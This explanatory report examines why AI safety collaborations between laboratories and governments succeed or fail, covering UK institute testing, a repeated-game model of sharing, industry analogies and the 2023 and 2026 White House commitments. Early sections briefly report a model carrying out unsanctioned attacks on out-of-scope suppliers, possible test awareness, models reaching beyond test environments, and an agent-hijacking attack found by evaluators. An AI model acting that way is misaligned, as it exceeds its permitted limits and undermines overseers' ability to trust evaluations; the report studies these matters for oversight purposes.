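# What makes AI safety collaborations between laboratories and governments succeed or fail

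## What joint AI safety bodies do and how to judge them

A joint AI safety body is a standing arrangement in which two or more organisations test AI models, share information about their risks or fund safety research together. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, an unreleased version of its model GPT-6.2 Astra. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the institute ran the model 12 times against a simulated company network between 10 and 13 November, and that the model captured its target, an administrator's password data, every time.

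Each side had something the other lacked. OpenAI supplied the model, without the protections against cyberattack that its public versions carry. The institute supplied people who know how real intrusions work and a network called Zero Energy, which it spent five months building. A company in OpenAI's position wants outside experts to tell it what its product can do, ideally before a criminal finds out, and the government wants to be warned. The Prime Minister saw the findings before the institute published them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, told them to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

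A laboratory can share much more with a government institute than a finished model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that, for joint work on biological misuse that began in May 2025, the company shared unreleased prototypes of its protective systems, model versions with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. With this access, the institute's staff could find weaknesses faster than an ordinary attacker, who would have none of it.

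### The basic terms

A frontier laboratory is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A model evaluation is a test in which researchers set a model tasks under controlled conditions and score the results. Evaluators ask at least three different things, and it is easy to mix them up:

- What can the model do if someone wants it to? Zero Energy is a test of this kind.
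- What does the model do without permission? In an earlier simulation the institute found that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports.
- How well do the safeguards hold? The biological work of 2025 was mostly about this.

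Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from giving harmful help. They include refusal training, filters that block dangerous requests, user monitoring, and account bans. Evaluators often ask the company to switch them off, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. The result then no longer describes the product the public gets.

A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the company releases the model, when the company can still repair it or hold it back. But the evaluation also happens under time pressure and in artificial surroundings. In Zero Energy, a setup error let the models reach internal servers from the start, though without passwords, so the runs measured what an intruder already inside the network could do and gave little evidence about breaking in from outside. No security team was watching the network either. In the test of unsanctioned attacks, the institute's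 main worry was that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

A third-party evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, is an organisation that assesses models or safety practices and is neither the developer nor a government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside assessment on the grounds that developers cannot fully foresee the risks their systems pose to the rest of the world and have commercial reasons to accept their own assessments.

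### Four kinds of arrangement

| Partners | Example | Began | What passes between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company with company | Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Safety practices, information about risks, money for research |
| Company with government | UK institute's voluntary testing agreements | November 2023 | Unreleased models in return for expert testing |
| Government with government | Agreement between the UK and US institutes | April 2024 | Joint tests, research findings, model access, staff |
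| Company with independent evaluator | METR's assessments of frontier models | 2023, when METR became independent | Access to models in return for an outside judgement |

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit funded by its member companies, which compete directly with one another. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that very few details of how they share information are public. Governments do not compete with the laboratories, but they depend on them for models to test, even when governments work together. The UK and US promised joint testing in their agreement, and by the end of 2024 their institutes had together evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to AISI's list of its work. Each test required the company to provide access to its model. The wider network of institutes, launched in May 2024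 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also depends on companies for models to test.

Independent evaluators are the most varied group. Some test a model for a short period, while embedded evaluators work inside a company with continuing access to its systems, documents and staff. They can also duplicate government testing, which is useful because two teams getting the same answer with different tests is stronger evidence than one team running its own test twice. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security firm Irregular, reports a 39% success rate on hard hacking challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved a challenge in the top "Elite" class. The UK institute, using different tasks, also found a sharp rise between those two models.

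### What governments designed the first institutes to do

The government institutes began as research bodies with no power to regulate. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the three that the UK, the US and Japan set up in 2023 and early 2024. All three were technical bodies with a narrow remit for the safety of advanced AI. The paper describes evaluations as central to their work, alongside research into how to test and secure models, standards for industry, and cooperation between governments, companies and scientists. The European Union's AI Office, which started at about the same time, did some of the same things but also regulated the whole European AI market.

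The British institute started with about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one started with $10 million and around a dozen staff. In 2024 critics were already complaining that the institutes specialised too narrowly, duplicated existing standards bodies, and were so close to industry that their impartiality was in doubt.

The powers that the institutes lack matter most for judging them now. A body that cannot demand a model or delay a launch needs the laboratory's consent for both. Britain's system was still voluntary in August 2026, when its AI minister defended it but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

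### Four tests of success

People who call one of these bodies a success may mean quite different things. Four tests keep the meanings apart:

1. Survival: the body keeps operating.
2. Delivery: the partners supply what they promised, whether models, money, staff or information.
3. Usable findings: the body produces findings that others can check or use.
4. Changed decisions: those findings alter what somebody does.

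Survival is the easiest measure to observe and the least informative, because when a body's name or mandate changes, whether it has survived or been replaced is partly a matter of judgment. The UK institute has run without a break since November 2023, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in its mandate within 15 months, from AI safety broadly to national security more narrowly. The US Commerce Department's testing unit began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

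Whether each party delivers what it agreed to is a stricter test, and a collaboration can fail it while everything else looks healthy. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* reports that Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026 without first letting the UK institute test it. The institute went on hiring, testing and publishing, and by October the AI minister was announcing access to the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic broke a promise without the text of the agreement, and the same problem arises whenever the terms are private.

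The UK institute does well at producing usable findings. Its testing software, Inspect, has been free since April 2024, and it publishes the flaws in its results alongside the results themselves. For example, it disclosed the setup error in Zero Energy, so readers can discount that result accordingly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which is critical of the institute in other respects, rates its accountability as adequate and its transparency above that of any voluntary regime.

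Publishing safety work does not ensure that anyone uses it. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who build safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The builders had little feedback on whether anyone used their benchmarks as intended, and they said they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety testing. An interview study cannot show how common this is, but the findings cast doubt on measuring a safety body by its publications.

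The best-documented effects of joint bodies on companies' decisions are repairs. In July 2025 the US centre's staff found two security holes in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They first thought the holes were useless to an attacker, but when they combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. The UK institute's biological work led to more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed its filters, enforcement and product settings in response. These effects are real, but such repairs are easy for a company to make, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention any launch that was delayed or stopped because of a test result.

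Zero Energy is harder to judge. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days of the test, and the institute's findings came out on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. OpenAI says it released the model with stricter safeguards and requires an extra security review for wider access. But it rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its own scale, so it may have planned those measures anyway. The clearest effect was on the organisations outside the arrangement that received the National Cyber Security Centre's advice.

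It therefore matters whose decisions an evaluation is meant to inform. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that money for independent evaluation could build a field that answers developers' questions very well but is poor at helping anyone else. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know how the model behaves with patients' records. A finding about catastrophic misuse may not help the hospital decide, even if it is correct, published and acted upon.

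The tests can give very different results for the same body. Suppose a ministry and two laboratories set up a testing centre with 20 staff and guaranteed funding for five years. The laboratories promise to hand over each new model a week before release, and they keep that promise. The centre needs a month to write each report, so it arrives three weeks after the launch. Nobody at either company is assigned to read the reports, and the ministry has no use for them. After five years, the centre is fully staffed, has produced a series of careful reports and holds a well-attended annual conference. It passes the tests of survival and delivery, and arguably of usable findings, but it has not changed any launch, safeguard or purchase.

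A good test of a harmless model should change nothing, so an unchanged launch does not prove that the test was pointless. It is better to ask what would have happened if the result had been bad. A clean result is informative if someone with the authority to delay the release had agreed beforehand which result would delay it, which nobody had done in the invented case.

### Five conditions

Stability, resources, shared language, commitment, and manageable capacity gaps might explain why some bodies pass more of these tests than others.

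Stability means that the mandate, leadership and political support last long enough for the work to finish. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that safety cooperation needs years or decades, while politics runs on shorter cycles. Its example is the 2023 US executive order that required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. The requirement ended when the administration changed.

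Even a modest partnership uses up resources, meaning money, skilled staff and computing power. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), written just before the network's first meeting, warned members that collaboration takes staff time at least, and that they should decide which kinds were worth it. Partners also need a shared language, with common definitions and measures, before they can compare results. The same paper found no agreement on what made a model "frontier" or a system "secure". Similarly, "the model broke into the network" can describe different results depending on whether the model started inside or outside the network.

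Commitment is a partner's readiness to keep a promise even when doing so harms its own interests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that without outside enforcement, a company cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards, and agreements collapse under competition. That seems too strong as a general rule, since British testing has run on voluntary agreements for three years, but the Mythos 5.1 episode suggests that the argument is partly right.

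A capacity gap is a large difference between partners in money, skilled staff, computing power or access to information. Some difference gives partners a reason to work together. *Bridging Boundaries* (2025), a guide to research partnerships on the safety of online platforms, advises seeking partners who share the project's goals and have complementary skills and resources. The gap becomes a problem when the weaker partner can no longer check what the stronger one tells it or build tests that are hard enough. Even the UK institute, which is among the best-equipped bodies of its kind, had expected that no model released in 2026 would complete Zero Energy.

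### How far the evidence goes

There are too few cases for meaningful statistics. Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or something like one in 2024, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. The history is also short, about three years from November 2023, so a body that looks durable may just not have had time to fail.

Much of the record comes from the participants themselves. OpenAI is the source for both the one-day repair and the UK institute's opinion that the biological safeguards became substantially stronger. Companies and institutes choose which collaborations to write about, and they rarely publicise tests that achieved nothing. Outside assessments help, but they disagree with the institutes' own records. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, in April 2026, described the United States as having withdrawn from joint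 testing and the International Network's coordinating role as increasingly nominal. Yet AISI lists a network meeting in Seoul that July, and a joint evaluation with the US centre of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Cooperation may have improved in between, or the two sources may define it differently.

The hardest problem is telling causes apart, because the five conditions tend to move together. A government that cares about an institute funds it, and the institute can then hire staff, which narrows the capacity gap and makes companies keener to take part. The lost access of September 2026 has at least three explanations. ITPro cites a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until American officials had tested them. ITPro also quotes the institute's director, who said that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to no organisation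 outside the United States. British officials told the Financial Times about a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. All three explanations may be true, and we can't tell whether a law would have made any difference, because there is no British institute with the same staff and legal powers to compare.

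## Giving partners reasons to join and to keep their promises

When a laboratory shares its safety work, much of the benefit goes to its rivals. Its staff spend time writing up a test method or a newly found weakness, and the write-up may reveal something about the next product. The companies that read it get the finding without that work or risk. A joint safety body therefore has to give partners a reason to join and a reason to keep contributing, even when a lapse might go unnoticed for months.

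Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps with both problems. It shows how long partners must expect to work together, and how quickly they must detect cheating, for sharing to be in their interest.

### A repeated game between two laboratories

Suppose laboratories A and B decide every three months whether to share their latest safety work. Sharing lowers the sharer's result by c = 3 and raises the other laboratory's by b = 4. Each cell gives A's result first and B's second.

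| | B shares | B keeps its work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A shares | 1, 1 | −3, 4 |
| A keeps its work | 4, −3 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, neither shares. If B shares, A gets 4 by keeping its work to itself and 1 by sharing. If B doesn't share, A gets 0 by keeping its work to itself and loses 3 by sharing. Either way, A does better by 3 if it doesn't share, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore get 0, although each would get 1 if both shared. This pattern is called the prisoner's dilemma.

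Repetition changes the choice because a partner that cheats can lose future sharing. Let δ (delta) be the chance that the partnership continues after each round. It may end for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as a takeover or a change of government. Future rounds, if they happen, count as much as the present one. B shares until it catches A cheating, then excludes A permanently. A can cheat for k rounds before B catches it.

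If A always shares, it earns b − c = 1 per round, for an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds:

(b − c) / (1 − δ)

If A cheats from the start, it earns b = 4 in each round before exclusion and nothing afterwards:

b(1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹) = b(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ)

Sharing lasts if honesty earns at least as much as cheating. Multiplying both amounts by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − bδᵏ, which simplifies to:

**δᵏ ≥ c/b**

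With c = 3 and b = 4, the right-hand side is 0.75.

| Rounds before exclusion (k) | Lowest δ at which sharing lasts | Expected length of the partnership at that δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 4 rounds |
| 2 | 0.87 | about 7.5 rounds |
| 3 | 0.91 | about 11 rounds |

So the longer cheating takes to detect, the longer a partnership must be expected to last to deter it. With three-month rounds, the expected life must be a year if partners catch cheating within one round, and nearly three years if detection takes three rounds. If nobody ever detects cheating, no partnership that might end is safe from it, because δᵏ shrinks towards zero as k grows.

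The threshold for δ is much lower if sharing also helps the sharer directly. When the US centre's staff told OpenAI about two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI could use the information at once, whether or not any other company ever shared anything. If a direct benefit of this kind is worth 2, the net loss from sharing falls from 3 to 1, and the threshold for k = 1 falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Even if detection takes three rounds, δ only has to reach 0.63. If the direct benefit were more than 3, a laboratory would share without any promise from a partner. This suggests that a new body should begin with the kinds of sharing its members would almost do anyway.

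The model simplifies by assuming that the two laboratories are identical, that they share everything or nothing, and that B never mistakes an honest failure for cheating. In practice, partners may disagree about whether a late or thin report breaks the agreement. Permanent exclusion is then dangerous, because one misunderstanding ends the partnership. By excluding A, B also gives up the 1 per round it was gaining, so A may expect B to relent. The model also keeps the stakes the same in every round, but a laboratory about to release an AI model far ahead of its rivals' may gain much more than 4 by cheating.

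Even when δ is high enough for sharing to last, "nobody shares" remains a stable outcome because neither side gains by being the first to share alone. Patience is therefore not enough to start cooperation. The table also leaves out the public, so two laboratories can rationally settle on less sharing than the people exposed to their products would want.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) described the same kind of problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, while all three worked at OpenAI. They use "cooperation" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety. A company defects when it cuts that investment to move faster, which leaves its rivals behind and gives them a reason to make the same cut. The companies may all end up in roughly the same positions in the race, but with riskier products.

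The paper identifies five factors that make cooperation more likely. They fit the game closely:

| Factor | What it means | Where it appears in the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | Each side expects the other to cooperate | The probability that a partner will share |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | The 1 that each gets when both share |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | The loss of 3 |
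| Low advantage | Exploiting a cooperator gains less | The gain of 4 |
| Shared downside | Mutual failure to cooperate hurts more | The 0 that each gets when neither shares |

Trust alone gives a partner no reason to share its work in a single round, although it is what people most often ask for. If A believes that B will share with probability p, A expects 4p − 3 from sharing and 4p from keeping its work, so sharing leaves A worse off by 3 even if A is certain that B will share.

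Trust starts to matter in the repeated game. Suppose that B either shares until A cheats or never shares at all, that A doesn't know which, and that detection takes one round. A should begin by sharing if the probability p that B is the sharing type is at least 3(1 − δ)/δ. A therefore has to be 75% confident in B when δ is 0.8, but only about 33% confident when δ is 0.9. If sharing also brings A the direct benefit of 2, the confidence it needs at δ = 0.8 falls to about 8%. Partners who barely trust one another can therefore still work together if the work benefits them directly and is likely to continue.

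The other factors also shift the threshold. If each laboratory lost 1 per round when none of them shared, perhaps because of accidents that damaged the whole industry, the k = 1 threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.6. OpenAI's plain-language version of the factors gives Risk Salon as an example of shared upside. Risk Salon hosts events where people who work on fraud, risk and compliance at different companies compare notes, mainly because it makes all of them better at their jobs.

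Askell and colleagues assume in this argument that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they point out that late entrants to a market often do better. They also think that one-round games make the problem look worse than it is, because real companies meet repeatedly. But they add that if AI progress becomes very fast, responsible development may come to resemble a one-round game. In the terms used above, δ falls, because a company that expects its next model to settle the race has little reason to care about later rounds.

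They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability and customers have already made unsafe products costly for the companies that sell them. If they are right, the industries with the best records of safety cooperation should be those where someone outside the group could penalize members for cheating. Two American industries offer a rough test.

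### Responsible Care: self-regulation without penalties

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

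The codes required firms to take certain actions but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to run a programme for reducing waste but could choose the size of the reduction. Each year it graded its own progress and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check it. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but never did, and antitrust law limited the penalties that competitors could impose on one another.

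The main study of the results is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data for 1987 to 1996 from the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which plants must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry.

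The firms that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, as one would expect if they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They were also dirtier than other firms in their sectors, and after joining they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did.

That last result calls for caution. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Their models explained only a small part of the variation, and members may have looked dirtier at the start only because they reported their emissions more honestly. The data do support the weaker conclusion that membership brought no visible improvement over non-membership.

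Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half in the same period, so a member could truthfully point to large reductions since joining. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme may have played no part in those reductions. Anyone who judges an AI safety body by how much its members have improved could likewise credit it with improvements it didn't cause.

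In the game's terms, Responsible Care had a very large k, because a firm could cheat for years without anyone excluding it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, warns that poor performers may join for cover, members may adopt the outward form of a standard without doing the work, and others may free-ride on the reputation that better firms build. By 2002, however, the industry had revised its codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002).

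AI differs from the chemical industry in three relevant ways, the first two of which favour AI. There are only a handful of frontier laboratories, so a member that contributes nothing is easier to spot than one chemical firm among 160. The public also knows the leading AI companies by name, whereas polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. But American law required chemical plants to publish comparable figures every year, and AI companies have no equivalent measure of how safely they operate, so a similar AI programme could fail without anybody being able to show it.

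### INPO: peer review with a regulator behind it

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every organisation operating or building a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had been a member continuously. INPO then had 27 members, a budget of $81.6 million and about 360 staff.

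INPO's main tool is a visit by experienced people from other plants. NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), a blog of the nuclear industry's trade body, quotes a government commission's description of a five-to-six-week inspection. The team spends two weeks preparing and studying the plant's data, then two weeks on site, and then reviews its findings. In 2006, members sent more than 600 people on short assignments, including these visits. About a third of INPO's technical staff are on loan from the industry, typically for 18 to 24 months. The visitors take ideas home, so the plants that lend them benefit directly.

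After a poor review, INPO's chief executive raises the problem with the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the member. INPO says it has never needed to, but suspension would make it hard for a utility to get insurance. The industry's collective insurer reads INPO's reports, and according to slides from CSIS, a plant's rating affects its premium and coverage. When some members resisted in the first five years, the industry responded with a review by senior executives, which gave INPO more authority.

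The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO with its own inspectors and the power to close a plant. King and Lenox quote the phrase "regulatory gorilla in the closet" for this role from Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO. INPO normally keeps its reports confidential, but King and Lenox report that it twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission inspected the plant itself and ordered it to shut down.

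By INPO's own figures, a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and by 2007 most had none. Radiation doses and industrial accidents both fell by a factor of seven. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because every operator belonged, which leaves no non-members to compare, and the regulator was also active throughout. In 2002 INPO had to report serious damage to the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant. It blamed the damage partly on a poor safety culture, which its reviews are meant to catch.

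Even so, the contrast with Responsible Care fits the theory. Askell and colleagues suggest that INPO did better because it had an agreement with a regulator that could monitor the scheme and punish offenders. King and Lenox draw a slightly different lesson, which may be more useful for AI. They propose that penalties work when "informed outsiders" administer them, meaning people who have no stake in the club but have enough information to judge its members. These could be state regulators, independent certifiers, or even journalists and campaigners with good data. In a later article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists an outside threat, impartial checks, and a forum for changing the rules as features of successful programmes.

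After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, a US government commission recommended a similar body for oil and gas. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, the commission's report presented it as a supplement to government oversight, not a replacement.

AI differs from nuclear power in ways that make INPO hard to copy:

- **Competition.** Regulation had reduced competition between nuclear utilities when they formed INPO. Frontier laboratories compete for the same customers and staff.
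- **Shared fate.** An accident at one reactor could threaten every operator's business. An AI company may hope that a rival's accident will send customers its way.
- **Time.** A reactor runs for decades, and inspectors can return to the same machine. A laboratory may replace its main model within months.
- **Outside control.** An American laboratory can release a model without an operating licence or a collective insurer's consent.

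All four make cooperation less likely in the model, by raising the gain from cheating, reducing the shared loss, shortening the time horizon or removing the penalty. INPO gives some hope on the first point, because utilities kept sharing safety information after deregulation, even as they began to compete in some areas.

### The White House commitments of 2023

AI companies made their first major set of promises to a government in July 2023, when seven of them agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models, share information on risks with governments and one another, protect their models' weights (the numerical values a thief would need to copy a model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated media, publish reports on their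 models, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change.

Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their commitments. Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from public documents in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that used the commitments' own wording. For each of the 16 companies, they searched for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two authors independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole group settled disagreements.

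The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic on 80% and Google on 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The results for individual promises vary even more:

- **Sharing information with government:** only OpenAI and Anthropic scored, because of their agreements to let the US centre test their models. Those agreements are the closest thing in the study to a working joint safety body.
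- **Sharing information with other companies:** nine of the 16 scored.
- **Protecting model weights:** the paper gives an average of 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores 0% in the paper's text and 100% in its table.
- **Labelling AI-generated media:** the average was 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and so passed automatically.

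The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the ten other companies averaged 41%. The comparison can't show that the Forum caused this gap, because its members were also the largest developers, were mostly among the first to sign, and had the staff to document what they did. Membership also directly helped companies on one indicator, which measured whether they belonged to a forum that shares information about risks. There is no sign here of the pattern in the chemical industry, where the worst performers were more likely to join.

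A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies may also have good reasons not to disclose how they guard their models. High scores are uncertain too, because the researchers gave credit for fairly minimal steps. They initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, largely because the promises, such as protecting children, were so vague. Above all, the study has no record of what the companies were doing before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the promises changed anything.

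In the repeated game, sharing survives because a partner notices cheating and responds. Cheating is harder to notice under these commitments. Outsiders who worked through hundreds of documents two years later often couldn't tell a broken promise from an unpublished success. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what counts as fulfilment, fit each company's business, and require a public report, perhaps after six months.

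### The White House Accord of 2026

Six companies made a new set of promises on 29 September 2026. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who now uses "super intelligence" as the official term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that each company agreed to create:

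1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

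The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached beyond their test environments, so the signatories had recently been reminded of a risk they shared.

The promises are more concrete than most from 2023, because an observer can at least check whether a company has an auditor and a board committee. But the Accord creates no legal requirements or penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so six auditors could use six different standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

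An auditor inside a company might discover a lapse within weeks, which would make k very small. Under the four layers, however, the auditor reports to the company's own board, and no one has to tell the other signatories or the government, who can't respond to a lapse they don't know about. How much an auditor can see and disclose will also depend on its contract with the company that pays it.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm also notes that the administration took a different approach in June, when it ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release.

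Officials and companies then agreed on dates. After a meeting on 3 December, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said that by 31 December each company would form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it planned to put the internal controls in place. The companies committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

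Deadlines make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, but they don't show whether an audit is any good. In the January review, each company will judge itself, which is also how Responsible Care measured progress. The Accord goes some way towards precision, one of the three improvements that Wang and colleagues asked for. But it makes the same demands of Nvidia, whose main business is chips, as of OpenAI, and its four layers include no public report.

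### Legal duties as a backstop

The European Union has taken the opposite approach for general-purpose AI models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or take it off the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

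The Accord's signatories have promised to work with an auditor, but they could stop without breaking any rule the Accord creates. The US state of Illinois has an audit law for AI. Where a law requires an audit, a company that skips it commits an offence, even if nobody proves that its model was dangerous.

The game shows why even a moderate penalty helps. If a company pays a fine of 2 when its partner catches it after one round, the threshold for δ falls from 0.75 to 0.5. With a fine of 3, cheating brings no net gain even in a single round, so it no longer matters how long the partnership is expected to last. The deterrent effect depends on the fine multiplied by the chance that the authority will impose it. A fine of 30 that a company expects to escape nine times in ten deters it no more than a fine of 3 that it is sure to pay.

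Legal duties also have gaps. The Commission's powers apply to models on the European market, and a company can respond by releasing a model elsewhere first. Neither law requires a laboratory to give the UK institute an unreleased model or to tell a rival about a new attack, so these kinds of cooperation go beyond the legal minimum.

### What voluntary terms do better

Voluntary terms are quick to agree. Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023, only months after GPT-4 came out. The European Commission, by contrast, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and waited more than five years for its powers over general-purpose models. Voluntary promises may also outlast the government that secured them. The 2023 commitments remained formally in place after the next administration cancelled the executive order on AI that had accompanied them.

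Another argument for voluntary terms is that people admit mistakes more readily if their words won't turn up in court or in a newspaper. INPO's members keep its reports confidential and avoid using them in litigation, and engineers would probably speak less freely to an inspector who could fine them. Finally, voluntary terms are flexible. Wang and colleagues note that companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment, pursue goals other than minimising legal risk, and use one approach across several countries. This flexibility matters because, as Askell and colleagues warned, a regulator may not understand the technology well enough to write good rules.

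These are real advantages, but the record suggests that they depend on somebody outside the arrangement checking what happens. Speed is of little use if nobody can tell two years later what happened. A promise that survives a change of government has passed only the easiest test of success, especially if no one was checking whether it was kept. The 2023 commitments were flexible partly because they were vague, which made them impossible to score with much confidence.

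INPO's experience with candour is better evidence for a mixed system than for a purely voluntary one. Its private reviews existed alongside public regulation from the start. If INPO learns of a defect that federal rules require the plant to report, it must make sure the regulator receives the report. Engineers could speak freely about poor habits and near misses because a different body, with its own inspectors, dealt with violations. AI companies could copy that division by keeping the details of an audit private while disclosing serious incidents and the auditor's overall verdict.

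It also matters whether companies believe that a law will follow if they fail. King's later work treats the threat of regulation as one thing that disciplines members, and a president who praises self-policing makes that threat less credible. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its measures into law as the technology develops. It would be sensible to run the audits voluntarily for a year or so and then write the parts that worked into law, with a penalty for companies that stop. But that requires someone outside the six companies to read enough of the audits to know which parts worked.

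## Setting up cooperation between competing companies

Competing laboratories have to decide what safety work to share, whom to share it through, what legal protection they need, and what the recipient may do with it. The early choices affect the later ones. For example, a company that only wants to warn its rivals about a new attack can do so through a non-profit at little legal risk, but two companies that want to delay their next models together may need a change in the law.

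### What to share

Competing companies can most easily share information that helps the recipient a lot and reveals little about the sender's next product, such as a report of a new jailbreak. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block, and one that works on Claude may also work on ChatGPT. Test results for an unreleased model are harder to share because they reveal more about what the company will release next.

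The table adapts a list of possible collaborations from *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, by Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk. It runs roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| What companies share | What they gain | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks and weaknesses | Rivals can repair their models before an attacker tries | A leak would give the attack to criminals |
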